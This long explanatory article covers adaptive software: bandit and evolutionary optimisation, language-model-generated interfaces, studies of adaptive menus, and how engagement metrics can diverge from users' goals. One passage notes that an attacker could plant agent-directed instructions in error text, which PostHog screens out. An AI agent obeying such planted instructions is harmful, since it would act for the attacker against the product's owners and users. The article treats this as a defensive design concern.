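# Adaptive software that changes itself in response to its users: feedback loops, unintended optimisation and the problem of evaluation

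## What adaptive software is and how it changes itself

Adaptive software changes its own interface, code or model in response to how people use it, without the user ordering each change. A menu that moves the most-used commands to the top is a small, old example. At the other extreme, an AI system reads records of what a product's users did, writes new code for the product, and measures what users do next. The field has not settled on a name. The analytics company Amplitude, in *How products improve themselves*, uses "self-improving product", while its competitor PostHog, in *What if your product built itself?*, prefers "self-driving".

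A simple invented case shows most of the difficulties. People install a company's budgeting app because they want to save money. That is their goal, meaning what they would, on reflection, want the software to help them achieve. The company cannot see the goal directly, because savings build up over months, often in accounts the app cannot access. The app does record, every day, how often each user opens it. So the company takes sessions per week as its signal, a measured behaviour that stands in for the goal, and sets the app to redesign itself to increase that number. People who look at their spending more often may well save more, but they may also look more often without saving any more.

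Customisation resembles adaptation, but the user orders the change, for example by dragging the savings chart to the top of the home screen. Software can combine the two. *Continuous Behavioral Synthesis for Adaptive Health Dashboards* (2026) describes a dashboard that users customise by rearranging it. A language model then uses those rearrangements, along with stated preferences and signs of attention, to keep adapting the layout.

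A video site that picks different clips for each visitor recommends content inside a fixed interface. *The Interface of Theseus* (Bernstein, 2026) likewise distinguishes an interface's content, which has long been dynamic, from the interface itself, which stays fixed. The distinction is blurred because the model that ranks the clips often retrains on viewers' clicks, and so goes through much the same cycle as adaptive software. Findings about recommender systems therefore partly apply to adaptive software.

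With ordinary updates, developers also study usage data and change products in response, but they decide on the change and write it themselves. In *Optimizing UX like an ML model*, Aagam observes that product managers already act as the optimisers of software when they gather feedback, add their own experience of the product, and plan the next version. Adaptive software does some or all of this work itself. Many current products automate only part of it, with the software proposing changes and an employee approving them.

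### The adaptation loop

Adaptive software repeats a cycle called the adaptation loop. It first records what the user does. The budgeting app logs each opening, each tap, and the screen from which the user left. The system then makes inferences from these logs. Some systems estimate what the user is trying to do. *Just-In-Time Objectives* (Lam, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to infer a user's goals from the context of their work and to generate interface options that fit. Other systems, including the budgeting app, only predict which version of a screen will produce more of the measured behaviour, and the app has no representation of saving.

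Next the system produces a change by picking one from a list that designers prepared, recombining listed parts, or writing something new. The change then goes to all users, a random share of them or a single person, with or without an employee's approval. The system then observes users again, but they are now using a different app, so the new data partly reflect the last change. Each cycle can take from under a second to several weeks.

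Before an adaptive system runs, people choose the signal, the objective, and what the system may change. Engagement signals, such as sessions, minutes and continued conversation, measure how much people use a product. Satisfaction signals, such as a thumbs-up, measure how pleased people say or show they are.

The objective is what the system must do with the signal. Different objectives can use the same signal. For example, "raise average sessions per week as far as possible" and "bring every user to one session a week, then stop" both count sessions. A ninth visit by somebody who has already finished their budget is an improvement under the first objective but makes no difference under the second.

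How far adaptive software can change itself depends on which parts it is allowed to change. The narrowest option is layout, such as the order of the panels or the colour of a button. Software that can change its code can add and remove features. Software with memory can store notes and read them on its next run. The deepest changes are to a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. The code editor Cursor, for example, trains a model on live use.

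*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that write and repair programs, distinguishes changing a program from changing the agent that works on it. A coding agent (a language model that can read files, run tests and edit code) can repair a program without changing itself. It evolves only if it updates the components that shape its later work, which the survey sorts into assets, architecture and model parameters, each a deeper intervention than the last. Passing tests show that the program works under the conditions checked, but showing that the agent has improved requires better decisions on later tasks.

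### Tests, bandits and rewards

The standard way to test whether a change raises the signal is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions and compares a measured outcome. Half of the budgeting app's users might get a home screen with a spending chart and half one with a savings target, and after two weeks the company compares the two groups' sessions per week. Because chance alone decides who sees which screen, a large enough difference between the groups is evidence that the screen caused it.

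A bandit algorithm moves users towards the better version while the experiment is still running. The name comes from a gambler who has to learn which of several slot machines pays by playing them. The app might start by sending five reminder texts to equal shares of users, then each day send more people the texts that led to more openings. The algorithm must keep testing options it has little data on while also using the best one found so far. It is designed to keep regret small, where regret is the loss from showing worse options along the way.

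In the broader setting of reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time, including reward that arrives long after the action. The budgeting app could learn a month's schedule of reminders this way. A reminder that gets the user to open the app today but leads them to switch off notifications tomorrow would then score badly, whereas it would score well with a simple bandit that counted only today's openings.

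When no existing number can serve as the reward, developers can train a reward model to predict which output people will prefer, and use its prediction as the score in training. Users of the app might choose between two summaries of their month many thousands of times, until a model can predict their choices and score summaries that nobody has yet seen. Aagam proposes treating a whole product as language-model developers treat a model, optimising it for user feedback. Wave, an Amplitude agent that proposes improvements to software products, uses a close relative of the reward model to filter its proposals. According to Amplitude's June 2026 account, a classifier predicts whether a person would give each proposal a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and Wave moves low-scoring proposals down the list or removes them before anyone sees them. Each human rejection supplies new training data.

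### From menus to pages that tune themselves

Early adaptive interfaces followed rules that programmers wrote. The best-known example is the personalised menus in Microsoft Office, which Microsoft stopped enabling by default after users complained that they were unpredictable. Research systems went further and built models of the user. They estimated, for example, how much effort an action would take or how well a person could control a pointer, and then selected among prepared layouts.

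Designers of commercial websites took a more statistical approach to optimising conversion, the share of visitors who take a desired action such as buying or signing up. A/B tests work well for comparing two versions but badly for thousands, and the number of versions grows quickly because a page with D slots and N alternatives for each has N^D possible layouts. Three slots with eight alternatives each already give 512.

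At Amazon, Hill, Nassif and colleagues (2017), in *An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization*, dealt with this by modelling the parts of a page instead of treating each layout as a separate thing to learn about. Their model estimates the chance of a purchase from a sum:

score = base weight + one weight for each piece of content shown + one weight for each pair of pieces shown together

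The pair weights capture cases in which an image and a text work well together though neither does much alone. The model ignores combinations of three or more elements, so the number of weights grows like N²D², which is far below N^D on a large page. Further weights can represent context, such as the time of day or the visitor's device or history, so the algorithm can choose different layouts for different people.

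The bandit part uses Thompson sampling. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the weights, which is wide where it has little data. For each choice, it draws one random set of weights, looks for the layout that scores best under them, shows that layout, and updates the distribution with the result. A layout that has rarely been tried has uncertain weights, so it sometimes scores high under a random draw and gets shown. To save time, the algorithm searches from a random layout, improving one slot at a time, and repeats this from several starting points instead of scoring every layout.

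Hill and colleagues tested this algorithm on a message promoting an Amazon service, which had 48 possible layouts. After one week, they saw 21% more conversions than with the median layout. The comparison shows that layout mattered and that the algorithm found a good one quickly. It does not measure the gain over the layout a competent designer would have picked.

Software can also adapt through evolutionary search. *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues, 2017) describes Ascend, a commercial system that uses this method to design web pages. A designer lists the elements that may vary and the values each may take. Ascend starts with pages that differ from the current one in a single element and shows each candidate to a small number of visitors (for example, 2,000). It keeps the better-performing half, then makes new candidates by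 recombining those pages and changing elements at random. The search does not need a statistically firm result for any single page before it moves on.

Their case study was a site that connects people with online education programmes. Nine elements gave 381,024 possible designs. In 60 days and four generations, Ascend tried 111 of them on 599,008 user interactions, and the best converted 8.22% of visitors, against 5.61% for the existing page. A separate A/B test on about 6,500 interactions then found a gain of 43.5%. That test is better evidence, because picking the highest of many noisy results tends to overstate how well the winner performs. The team worked for the company that sold Ascend, and other sites may have had less to gain, although people had already tuned the existing page by hand with standard tools.

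The winning designs had bright backgrounds that drew the eye to the search box. *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* (2020) describes the evolved sign-up box in another example as "brash and bold" and unlikely to have come from a human designer. The experiment counted conversions. It did not measure whether more visitors ended up on a course that suited them, just as the budgeting app does not measure saving. Miikkulainen and colleagues also noted that the method would optimise any measurable outcome, including user retention, and proposed running it permanently so that pages keep up with changing trends.

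*Enhancing Evolutionary Conversion Rate Optimization via Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2018) combined the two techniques, using a bandit to decide which evolving candidates should get more visitors. In all of this work, though, people wrote the parts that the algorithm combined. The algorithm could discover that a white button went well with a coloured background only if a designer had listed both as options.

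### Interfaces that language models write

With language models, software can write new options instead of only choosing from a fixed list. According to its documentation, the website optimisation service Coframe still uses a bandit algorithm to spread visitors over several versions of a page and drop the weak ones. A language model then writes a replacement based on the earlier versions and their results. By default, 5% of visitors continue to see the original page for comparison, and a person must approve each new version unless the customer turns on automatic approval.

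A generated interface goes further, because a model writes it for one user or one task when it is needed. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues had a language model build an interface for the user's request, planning it as a set of screens and the actions that lead from one to another. Google built a research prototype that simulates a whole operating system this way. After each click, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, writes the next screen from a fixed set of rules and a record of the user's last action. The rules, which Google calls a "UI constitution", set constants such as the styling and the format of the home screen. The record includes which button the user clicked, in which app, and what text was in the box.

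The prototype can also take a user's earlier actions into account, so a calculator may look different to someone who was just using a shopping cart than to someone who was booking travel. By default it generates every screen anew, and opening the same folder twice can show different contents. To prevent this, Google offers an optional store that lets the system reuse a screen when the user returns to it. Google presents the prototype as a concept and describes no step that checks whether a screen helped, so the prototype responds to what users do without optimising anything.

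Runway, a company known for video generation, presents a model called Solaris in *Introducing Solaris* (31 August 2026). Solaris uses no program code for the visible interface and instead draws it frame by frame, as video, while the user clicks and drags. A language model infers what the user wants and determines how the scene should change, and Solaris renders the result. In a shop built this way, a visitor could drag a shirt from a rack onto a picture of themselves.

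Runway tested Solaris against interfaces that Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, had written in code. About 250 participants made nearly 7,500 comparisons over 30 interactions. For following the instruction, they preferred Solaris in 61% of comparisons and the coded version in 24%. For natural behaviour, they preferred Solaris in 71% and the coded version in 21%. Runway ran the study itself, and its examples, such as an object floating upward or a camera panning across a coast, are things a video model should do well. Participants did not have to find a setting or read a balance. Runway's list of unsolved problems includes stable, legible text, long sessions, support for blind users' screen readers, and convincing wrong answers. These are serious gaps for a budgeting app, which consists mostly of figures. Solaris is open only to applicants for early access, and The Indian Express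 describes it as an early research system.

Bernstein argues that interfaces are static because building them was expensive, and that coding agents are making it cheap. With a model of who the user is and what they need, software can build an interface for the situation at hand and discard it afterwards. Someone shopping for a laptop would get a comparison tool built around their own habits, perhaps with a simulation of how their favourite game would run on each machine. Designers would write guidelines for the software that generates the interfaces, and might never see the screens that reach users.

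Bernstein addresses the main objection, which is that people rely on familiarity and an interface that keeps changing prevents it. He answers that usefulness can outweigh bad design, as it did with the file-sharing program Napster, which people adopted although it was confusing. The comparison is limited because Napster was confusing in the same way every day, so its users could learn it. His two-page position paper includes no experiment and leaves open whether people would accept a changing interface if the software were useful enough.

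### From usage data to code

Companies have long had analytics and A/B tests, but according to *The Decisions We Keep for Ourselves*, an essay by a developer of self-rewriting software, they lacked a machine that could decide what to change and write the change. Coding agents can now do both. In *Autonomous product loops*, Treybig counted ten or more companies whose agents monitor running software for errors and propose repairs, but almost none whose agents do the same with data on how people use a product. By the summer of 2026 this had begun to change, though in most of the available products a person still approves the release.

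PostHog's system takes in error reports, support messages and session replays (recordings of what users did on screen). A language model first discards any that look malicious, since an attacker could trigger an error whose text contains instructions for an agent. The system then groups those that seem to concern the same problem, and once a group is significant enough, a research agent investigates it in the code and usage data. If the problem is clear, an agent writes a fix and opens a pull request, a proposed code change that waits for review. The system refers product decisions to a person. PostHog warns that an agent given a complaint as vague as "onboarding is broken" will change something regardless, so the system must screen out such complaints.

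PostHog's *The self-improving loop* states that pull requests are off by default and that nothing reaches users unless someone merges it. After a merge, the system checks whether the targeted metric moved and uses the result as a new signal. The feature is available to customers, and PostHog's *Inbox* labels it an open beta.

Amplitude's Wave works similarly, and Amplitude reports its results more frankly. In one case, session replays showed users pressing "stop" on a running AI response and losing their whole conversation. At least seven complaints described the same problem, and about 30% of the affected sessions ended within a minute. An agent wrote the fix and an engineer approved it. Adaptation is least controversial in cases like this, where the users' goal and the measured behaviour supported the same change. Of all Wave's proposals for Amplitude's own code, staff said they would do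 about half, and around 11% shipped. On a new, low-stakes app that an engineer left alone for a week, the loop shipped 101 features. Amplitude reports that each came with a recording of it working, but the recordings are not evidence that anybody wanted the features.

Wave was in closed beta that June. Amplitude's *Build self-improving products*, an undated product page, offers it to paying customers and describes a setting that lets low-risk changes go out without review. The company says that most teams start by approving every change themselves, and that running without a human is for now mostly limited to low-risk changes and systems that customers build themselves.

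A narrower use comes from the investment company Thrive Holdings and OpenAI. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a tax product for accountants in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helps turn feedback from live use into improvements.

Fimo, a platform for websites that agents maintain, first aimed for full autonomy. Its co-founder Burgy (2026), in *Why Your Website Should Never Stop Changing*, reports that customers hesitated when they saw it. They gladly let agents fix broken links and add missing image descriptions, but these chores follow rules and need no data on visitors, so they are more automated maintenance than adaptation. Customers disagreed among themselves about other changes. For example, making dark mode the default is a trivial edit to a developer but a statement about the brand to a designer. Fimo now lets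 each person decide what each agent may change, and if nobody responds by a deadline, the agent goes ahead. The site's owners have this control, but its visitors do not, and neither would the users of the budgeting app.

Helium, a start-up for mobile apps, plans software much closer to the budgeting app. *We’ve raised $2M to build self-improving software* sets out its plans for the coming year. The software would rework an app's introduction for each user, send messages to keep people engaged, test prices, and build features such as referral programmes and streaks, which are counters that reward users for returning every day. The stated aims are engagement, retention and revenue.

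## When adaptation helps users and when it gets in their way

Even if a company adapts its software only to save users effort, and not to bring them back more often, users still have to notice each change and learn where things have gone. Researchers have tried since the 1980s to measure whether the effort saved outweighs this extra effort. *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2006) listed seven earlier studies. The results favoured adaptive interfaces in two, went against them in two and were inconclusive in three.

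Adaptation can help because modern programs are large. Most people use only a small part of a program, and different people use different parts, yet a designer has to pick one arrangement for everybody. Users could rearrange the program themselves, but few do. Willison (2006), in *27th June 2006*, reports from Microsoft's blog about the Office interface that 98% of people never customised their toolbars. In the budgeting app, someone who splits the rent with flatmates and someone who is paying off a credit card would benefit from different home screens, but probably neither will ever open the settings to build one.

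### Accuracy and predictability

Accuracy is how often the adaptation is right, such as how often a changing toolbar contains the button the user needs. Predictability is how well the user can foresee what the software will do, which is easiest when it follows a simple rule. Designers often have to trade one for the other. Anyone can understand a toolbar that shows the most recently used buttons. A machine-learning model that also uses the time of day and the last few actions may be right more often, but nobody could tell in advance what it will show.

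Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) varied predictability and accuracy separately in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*. They gave Microsoft Word an extra toolbar whose eight buttons changed as people worked. Every button also stayed in its usual place, so users could ignore the new toolbar, an arrangement known as a split interface. Participants had to find and click a button pictured on the screen, 60 times in each round.

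Each of the 23 volunteers completed four rounds. The toolbar held the right button 50% of the time in two rounds and 70% of the time in the other two. At each level of accuracy, one round followed a predictable rule, showing the eight most recently used buttons, and the other changed the buttons at random to imitate an algorithm that is as hard to understand as possible. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

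| | Random, 50% accurate | Random, 70% accurate | Predictable, 50% accurate | Predictable, 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per round (seconds) | 196 | 176 | 199 | 177 |
| Use of the toolbar when it held the right button | 69% | 89% | 73% | 84% |
| Useful | 3.36 | 4.77 | 3.73 | 4.77 |
| Frustrating | 4.23 | 2.55 | 3.50 | 2.73 |
| In control | 3.19 | 4.27 | 4.41 | 5.05 |
| Knew when the toolbar would help | 1.95 | 2.64 | 3.24 | 4.24 |

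Higher accuracy cut about 20 seconds from each round, while predictability made no significant difference to speed. Both made people feel more in control. Participants found the random toolbar at 70% accuracy more useful and less frustrating than the predictable one at 50%. Gajos and colleagues had expected predictability to matter more for satisfaction.

The result is striking because random changes are the hardest to predict. But the session took less than an hour, and the experimenters told people which button to press, so nobody had a chance to form habits that an unpredictable toolbar could break. All four versions adapted, so the experiment also cannot show that adapting beats leaving the interface alone. The evidence for that comes from the team's other laboratory studies. *Decision-Theoretic User Interface Generation* (Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock, 2008) reports that split interfaces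 consistently beat fixed ones on speed and satisfaction.

A short calculation shows why the split design does well. Let p be the accuracy, S the time that a right adaptation saves, and L the time that a wrong one costs. The average gain per action is

pS − (1 − p)L

which is positive only if p is greater than L/(S + L). Suppose the budgeting app copies one button to the top of the screen. If a correct choice saves two seconds and a wasted glance costs one, the adaptation pays off at any accuracy above one third. Now suppose the app moves the button instead of copying it, and a user who looks in the old place loses six seconds. The app then has to be right more than three times out of four.

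Predictability can reduce L, since a user who knows the toolbar won't help has no need to look at it. Gajos and colleagues found some evidence of this when they tracked the eyes of 16 participants. People looked at the toolbar first and failed to find the button there 41% of the time in the random rounds, but 34% in the predictable ones. The sample was small, and there was no corresponding improvement in overall times.

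### Fitting a layout to one person

*Automatically Generating Personalized User Interfaces with Supple* (Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock, 2010) describes SUPPLE, a research system that treats screen design as a problem of minimising the user's expected effort. SUPPLE starts from a list of what the interface must let people do, with no instructions about how it should look. For a classroom controller, the list might include setting a light level from 0 to 10 and switching on a projector. SUPPLE can present the light level as a slider, a list or a drop-down menu, and can put the projector on the same screen or behind a tab. It also takes into account the screen size, the controls available on the device, and a record of the order in which somebody has used the functions.

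For each possible layout, SUPPLE adds up the effort that the recorded actions would have taken:

cost of a layout = sum over all recorded actions of (effort of getting to the control + effort of operating it)

Frequent actions count many times in this sum, so the layout with the lowest total gives them the most convenient controls. It also tends to put controls side by side if the person uses them one after the other. SUPPLE cannot try every layout, because a single stereo controller has about 2.8 × 10^17 of them. Instead, it builds layouts piece by piece and calculates the lowest cost each could have once complete. If that minimum is higher than the cost of the best complete layout so far, SUPPLE abandons the unfinished layout and every layout that could be built from it. With a cost function designed for fast searching, it typically found the best layout in under a second.

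The effort figures can come from the user's opinions or performance. Users give their opinions by comparing pairs of controls and picking the one they prefer, and a program adjusts the figures to match their choices. To measure performance, the system tests users on pointing, dragging, clicking and selecting from lists, then uses the results to predict how long each control would take them.

Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock tested the layouts with 11 people who had motor impairments and 6 who did not. Each person used three dialog boxes, two of them copied from Word, in a standard version, a version based on their preferences and a version based on their measured abilities. With the ability-based version, people with impairments worked 28% faster than with the standard one, and the others 18% faster. With the preference-based version, the gains were only 10% and 4%. Across both groups, the error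 rate fell from 3.96% with the standard version to 0.93% with the ability-based one. People saved most of the time while operating the controls, because SUPPLE had replaced drop-down menus with lists and buttons that needed a single click.

The layouts differed widely from person to person. One participant, who moved the pointer quickly but inaccurately, received large targets that required more scrolling. Another, who moved it slowly but accurately, received small targets that all fit on one screen. An IT consultant who controlled a trackball with his chin was the slowest participant with the standard dialogs. According to Gajos and colleagues, the generated dialogs closed nearly half of the gap between him and the participants without impairments. *Automatically generating user interfaces adapted to users' motor and vision capabilities* reports a preliminary study in which one woman completed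 tasks she could not do at all with a standard interface. The other participants saved 20% of their time on average, with results ranging from 3% slower to 43% faster.

The larger study's set-up may explain some of the advantage. The generated dialogs could take up more of the screen than the standard ones. An animated frame also led participants to each control in turn, so the measured times exclude most of the searching that an unfamiliar layout would require. SUPPLE built each layout once, from one round of tests, and then left it unchanged, so its users were spared the repeated relearning that continually adapting software may require.

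People also cared about more than speed. Participants without impairments worked faster with the ability-based dialogs but had no overall preference between them and the standard ones. They rated the ability-based dialogs 3.24 out of 7 for attractiveness, against 5.14 for the standard ones. Gajos and colleagues accept that human designers will usually do better for typical users, and offer SUPPLE for people whom the standard design serves badly.

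### Office 2000's personalised menus

Microsoft tried adaptive menus on far more people. By the late 1990s Office had so many commands that the press called it bloated, so Office 2000 made the menus look shorter by showing only the popular items at first. The rest appeared after a few seconds, or when the user clicked an arrow at the bottom. The short menu changed with use, gaining commands the person chose often and losing those they never used.

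In *Combating the Perception of Bloat (Why the UI, Part 3)*, on Microsoft's Office interface blog, Jensen Harris explains why Office's adaptive menus failed. No initial short menu suited everyone, because users as a group use a very wide range of commands. Anyone who didn't find a command in the short menu had to open the long one and start again from the top, because the extra items appeared among those they had already read. The sorting algorithm was also wrong often enough that the menus seemed random, and a command could be there one day and gone two days later.

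A wrong guess in a split interface wastes a glance, but in Office 2000 it hid the command and made the user read the menu twice. This made L high in the calculation above, so the algorithm needed to be more accurate than it was. Predictability was also low because the rule for promoting and demoting commands was complex. Bott (2005), in *Tip of the day*, found the menus confusing for both novices and experts, and told readers how to turn them off.

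According to Microsoft, most customers did turn the adaptive menus off, especially in companies. Harris gives no figures for this or for how much time users lost to the menus, so his account rests on an insider's judgement. He also explains why capable designers chose such an awkward mechanism. Word's top-level menus had kept the same structure since 1989, and many customers valued that because it spared them retraining. The designers could therefore hide items but not reorganise them.

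In *The End of Personalized Menus* (Microsoft, January 2006), Harris announced that Office 2007 would show full menus by default in the programs that still had menus. Users could switch personalised menus back on. Most comments under the post celebrate the change, but one describes a problem that personalised menus caused for other people. A support worker tells a caller to choose the seventh item in a menu, and the caller has only six. Instructions, training courses and help from a colleague depend on people seeing the same screen.

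In the main programs, Microsoft replaced the menus with the Ribbon, a strip of buttons that stayed in place. A comment under Microsoft's *designing against a degrading experience* (2006) quotes one of the design goals, "Day 1 looks like Day 101". This stability also had a drawback. As Gajos and colleagues point out, the Ribbon in Office 2007 did not let people move, add or delete buttons, which the older toolbars had allowed.

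### Recent user studies

Newer systems can learn from much richer information than a count of menu clicks. In *Integrating Human Feedback into a Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gaspar-Figueiredo, Fernández-Diego and colleagues (2025) trained a separate program for each of 33 master's students in computer science. The students first watched short clips of an interface changing its layout, font size, colours, menus and amount of detail, and repeatedly chose the better of two clips until they had ranked all 64. Each program then learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combined a general model of what engages people, based on 25 users of a shopping site, and a model of that student's choices.

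Each student then used one adaptive and one fixed interface, one for planning a trip and the other for choosing online courses. The researchers varied the order and which interface went with which task. Satisfaction averaged 6.90 out of 10 with the adaptive interface and 5.93 with the fixed one. Engagement averaged 3.41 and 3.18 out of 5, based on a questionnaire about attention, appearance, novelty and similar qualities, not how often people would return. The study did not measure whether the students planned a better trip or finished sooner.

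Both differences were statistically significant, but neither shows that continuous adaptation caused the improvement. The students had already told the system which designs they liked, and might have been just as pleased with a fixed screen built from those answers. A questionnaire that scores novelty also favours a changing interface on first use. The team's earlier study used one model, trained on the experimenter's preferences, for everybody and found no significant difference from a fixed interface. The two studies differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that adaptation is only worthwhile when it fits the individual.

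When a language model writes the interface, the user can also steer the result during the task. For *DuetUI*, Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) first asked 12 people to design their ideal interface for planning a trip and for moving to a new city. After seeing a first attempt, all 12 worked out in stages what they wanted. Eleven had trouble judging what the AI could do, and some avoided the drawing tool because they doubted the AI would understand their sketches.

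DuetUI therefore builds the interface step by step. A language model breaks the task into parts and produces a first screen, the user changes things on it, and the model uses those changes to decide what to generate next. Xu and colleagues compared DuetUI with a baseline system in a study of 24 people, using interaction logs and participants' opinions. They report that DuetUI made people more efficient and was easier to use. This study comes closer to testing task success than preference ratings or Runway's comparison of Solaris with coded interfaces do. It is weaker evidence about software that changes unprompted, because DuetUI's users see each change as a response to something they have just done.

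### Familiarity and usefulness

People who use a program every day learn to reach for its buttons from memory. Critics of generated interfaces argue that constant change destroys this skill. Bernstein cites *Against Generative UI* (2024), by Okopnyi, Nordberg and Guribye, as an example of this criticism. He concedes that interfaces built on demand break the long-standing design principle of consistency, and that earlier adaptive interfaces largely failed with users.

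His reply, that people will put up with a confusing tool if it is useful enough, needs an example of something that only a generated interface could offer. Bernstein suggests a single screen for a project that is spread over a chat program, a code editor and a to-do list, each made by a different company. Software that can read all three could build this screen, which none of the companies would have designed. The benefit is plausible, but it comes from combining the information, so the screen could stay the same from day to day.

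The value of familiarity depends largely on how often a person repeats a task. Somebody who buys a laptop every five years has no habits to lose, so the objection largely doesn't apply to Bernstein's example of a comparison tool built for a single purchase. The budgeting app could reasonably generate a new screen for a one-off question, such as whether the user can afford to move house, but leave the bank balance where it is, because somebody who checks it every morning would lose a great deal if it moved.

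Designers can also include familiarity in the optimisation. Gajos and colleagues extended SUPPLE's cost function with a term for how much a new layout differs from one the user has already seen, so that a program looks similar on a phone and on a desktop computer. The same term could restrain changes over time:

total cost = expected effort + weight × difference from the familiar layout

SUPPLE would then change a screen only if the saving in effort outweighed the disruption. The weight given to disruption is hard to choose. It ought to be higher for a daily user than for a new one, and higher still for someone who relies on written instructions.

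### Whether resistance is aversion to algorithms

*The Decisions We Keep for Ourselves*, an essay by a developer of self-rewriting software, offers a different explanation for why people resist such software. It compares the resistance to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm even when it does better than a person. The essay describes an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) in which people who watched a model outperform human forecasters still went back to human judgement after seeing it make mistakes, even when this cost them money.

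Other experiments found that people favoured the algorithm, for example when estimating a stranger's weight from a photograph. The essay explains the difference by citing Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), who found that aversion to algorithms depends on how subjective people think a task is. People accept a machine's directions or weather forecast, but prefer a friend's guess about which jokes they will find funny, even when the algorithm guesses better. By analogy, software teams let machines tune technical settings but resist letting them decide what the product should become.

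This describes product owners quite well. Fimo's customers made about the same distinction when they welcomed automatic repairs to broken links but disagreed about dark mode. However, the essay's examples all concern product teams, and the evidence on users suggests the opposite. The toolbar in the 2008 experiment failed in 30% to 50% of cases. Participants' average estimates of its accuracy, 50.0% and 69.0%, were almost exactly right, and they used it more when it was more accurate. Office users who turned off the personalised menus were rejecting an algorithm that Microsoft itself said made their work harder.

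The participants without impairments in the SUPPLE study come closest to aversion, since they worked faster and made fewer errors with the generated dialogs but did not prefer them. Yet they found those dialogs ugly, and a person may reasonably choose to work slightly slower to use a screen they like looking at.

The analogy has a further weakness. A forecast turns out right or wrong, so the experimenters could show that people were making a mistake. In the essay's example, an AI redesigns a sign-up process and raises activation, the share of new users who start using the product, by 7%. A team that objects may doubt that activation measures how well the product serves its purpose. The essay calls such resistance "ego dressed up as caution", which assumes that the change was an improvement. Its practical advice to let people see and undo changes is sounder, because an undo button reduces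 the harm a wrong adaptation does to the user, whatever the reason for their reluctance.

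## Inferring what users want from what they do

Whether a 7% rise in activation is an improvement depends on what the new users wanted, and "want" can mean several things. Suppose a user of the budgeting app opens it at midnight because she can't sleep. Her impulse is to ease her worry, which a glance at her balance will do for a few minutes. Her request is what she asks the app for, such as a list of everything she spent this month. Her goal, on reflection, is to save £6,000 for a deposit on a flat. Her welfare is how well her life goes, which may depend on things she has not considered. She might be better off going to sleep, or paying off an expensive credit card before she saves anything.

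An app can serve one of these and neglect the others. A midnight balance alert satisfies the impulse. A list of 140 transactions meets the request but does not help her save for the deposit. An app built around her welfare might refuse to open at night, but then the company would have to know better than she does how she should live. An app that aims at her goal leaves that judgement to her, but her goal is what she would want on reflection, and no log records that. Asking her in a pop-up may not reveal it either, because she may answer as hastily as she opened the app.

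### From choice to value

Companies rely on behaviour partly because they have so much data on it, but there is also a respectable argument for trusting it. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report. As Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, note, economists have usually given revealed preferences more weight, because what people say may not predict what they do and may depend on who is asking. The argument runs:

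1. People choose what they value.
2. Behaviour shows what people choose.
3. Therefore, behaviour shows what people value.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that people do not always choose what they value. In their example, a party guest standing next to a bowl of potato chips soon eats nearly all of them. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping somebody would move it out of reach. The same inference would probably have been right if the bowl had held salad.

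Apps also record actions that the user didn't choose. An app may log a session because she hit a notification while trying to dismiss it, or because her daughter was playing with the phone. When she does choose, she can choose only from what the app offers. Someone who taps "remind me tomorrow" every day may do so only because the other button deletes her savings plan.

Even if a user chose to open an app and valued doing so, it follows only that this visit seemed better to her than no visit. An app that tries to increase sessions assumes something more, roughly that she would value a tenth visit as much as the first. People value going to the dentist, for example, without wanting to go more often. Stray and Hadfield (2023), in *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, accept that clicks contain useful information about what matters to people, but point to clickbait as proof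 that people also click on things that are no good.

### A user with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues model the potato-chip problem mathematically. The platform in their model is designed to make users happy rather than to make a profit, but it can observe only what users do. If users still end up worse off, the cause is how the platform infers what they want, not the pursuit of profit.

In the model, a user looks at a feed one item at a time and has two selves. The reflective self thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. The impulsive self responds first, and only to the item on the screen. The item appeals to it with probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content. When the item appeals, the user goes on to the next one without deciding anything. The reflective self can decide whether to stay or leave only when an item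 doesn't appeal to the impulsive self.

While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. After each item, its interest continues with probability q. Every item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. Once the interest has gone, further items bring the reflective self nothing and still cost W, but it cannot leave until the impulsive self lets go. A visit therefore consists of a stretch with interest and possibly a stretch without it:

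expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit to the reflective self = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self can foresee all this, so the user stays away altogether if the expected benefit is negative.

Suppose the budgeting app adds a feed of short cards about the user's spending, with v = 2 and W = 1. The formulas then give these results for five versions of the feed:

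| Version of the feed | p | q | Cards per visit | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |
| Plain, but interesting for longer | 0 | 8/9 | 9 | 9 |

Making the plain feed very moreish raises the number of cards the user views from five to nine, because she keeps scrolling after she has lost interest. The four extra cards take up her time and give her nothing, so her benefit drops from 5 to 1. If the cards instead stay interesting for longer, she also views nine, but her benefit rises to 9. The two feeds would score the same in an A/B test on cards per visit.

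If the company keeps increasing p, visits get longer until they reach ten cards, where the benefit is zero. Beyond that point the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the version with the longest sessions always gives the reflective self no benefit.

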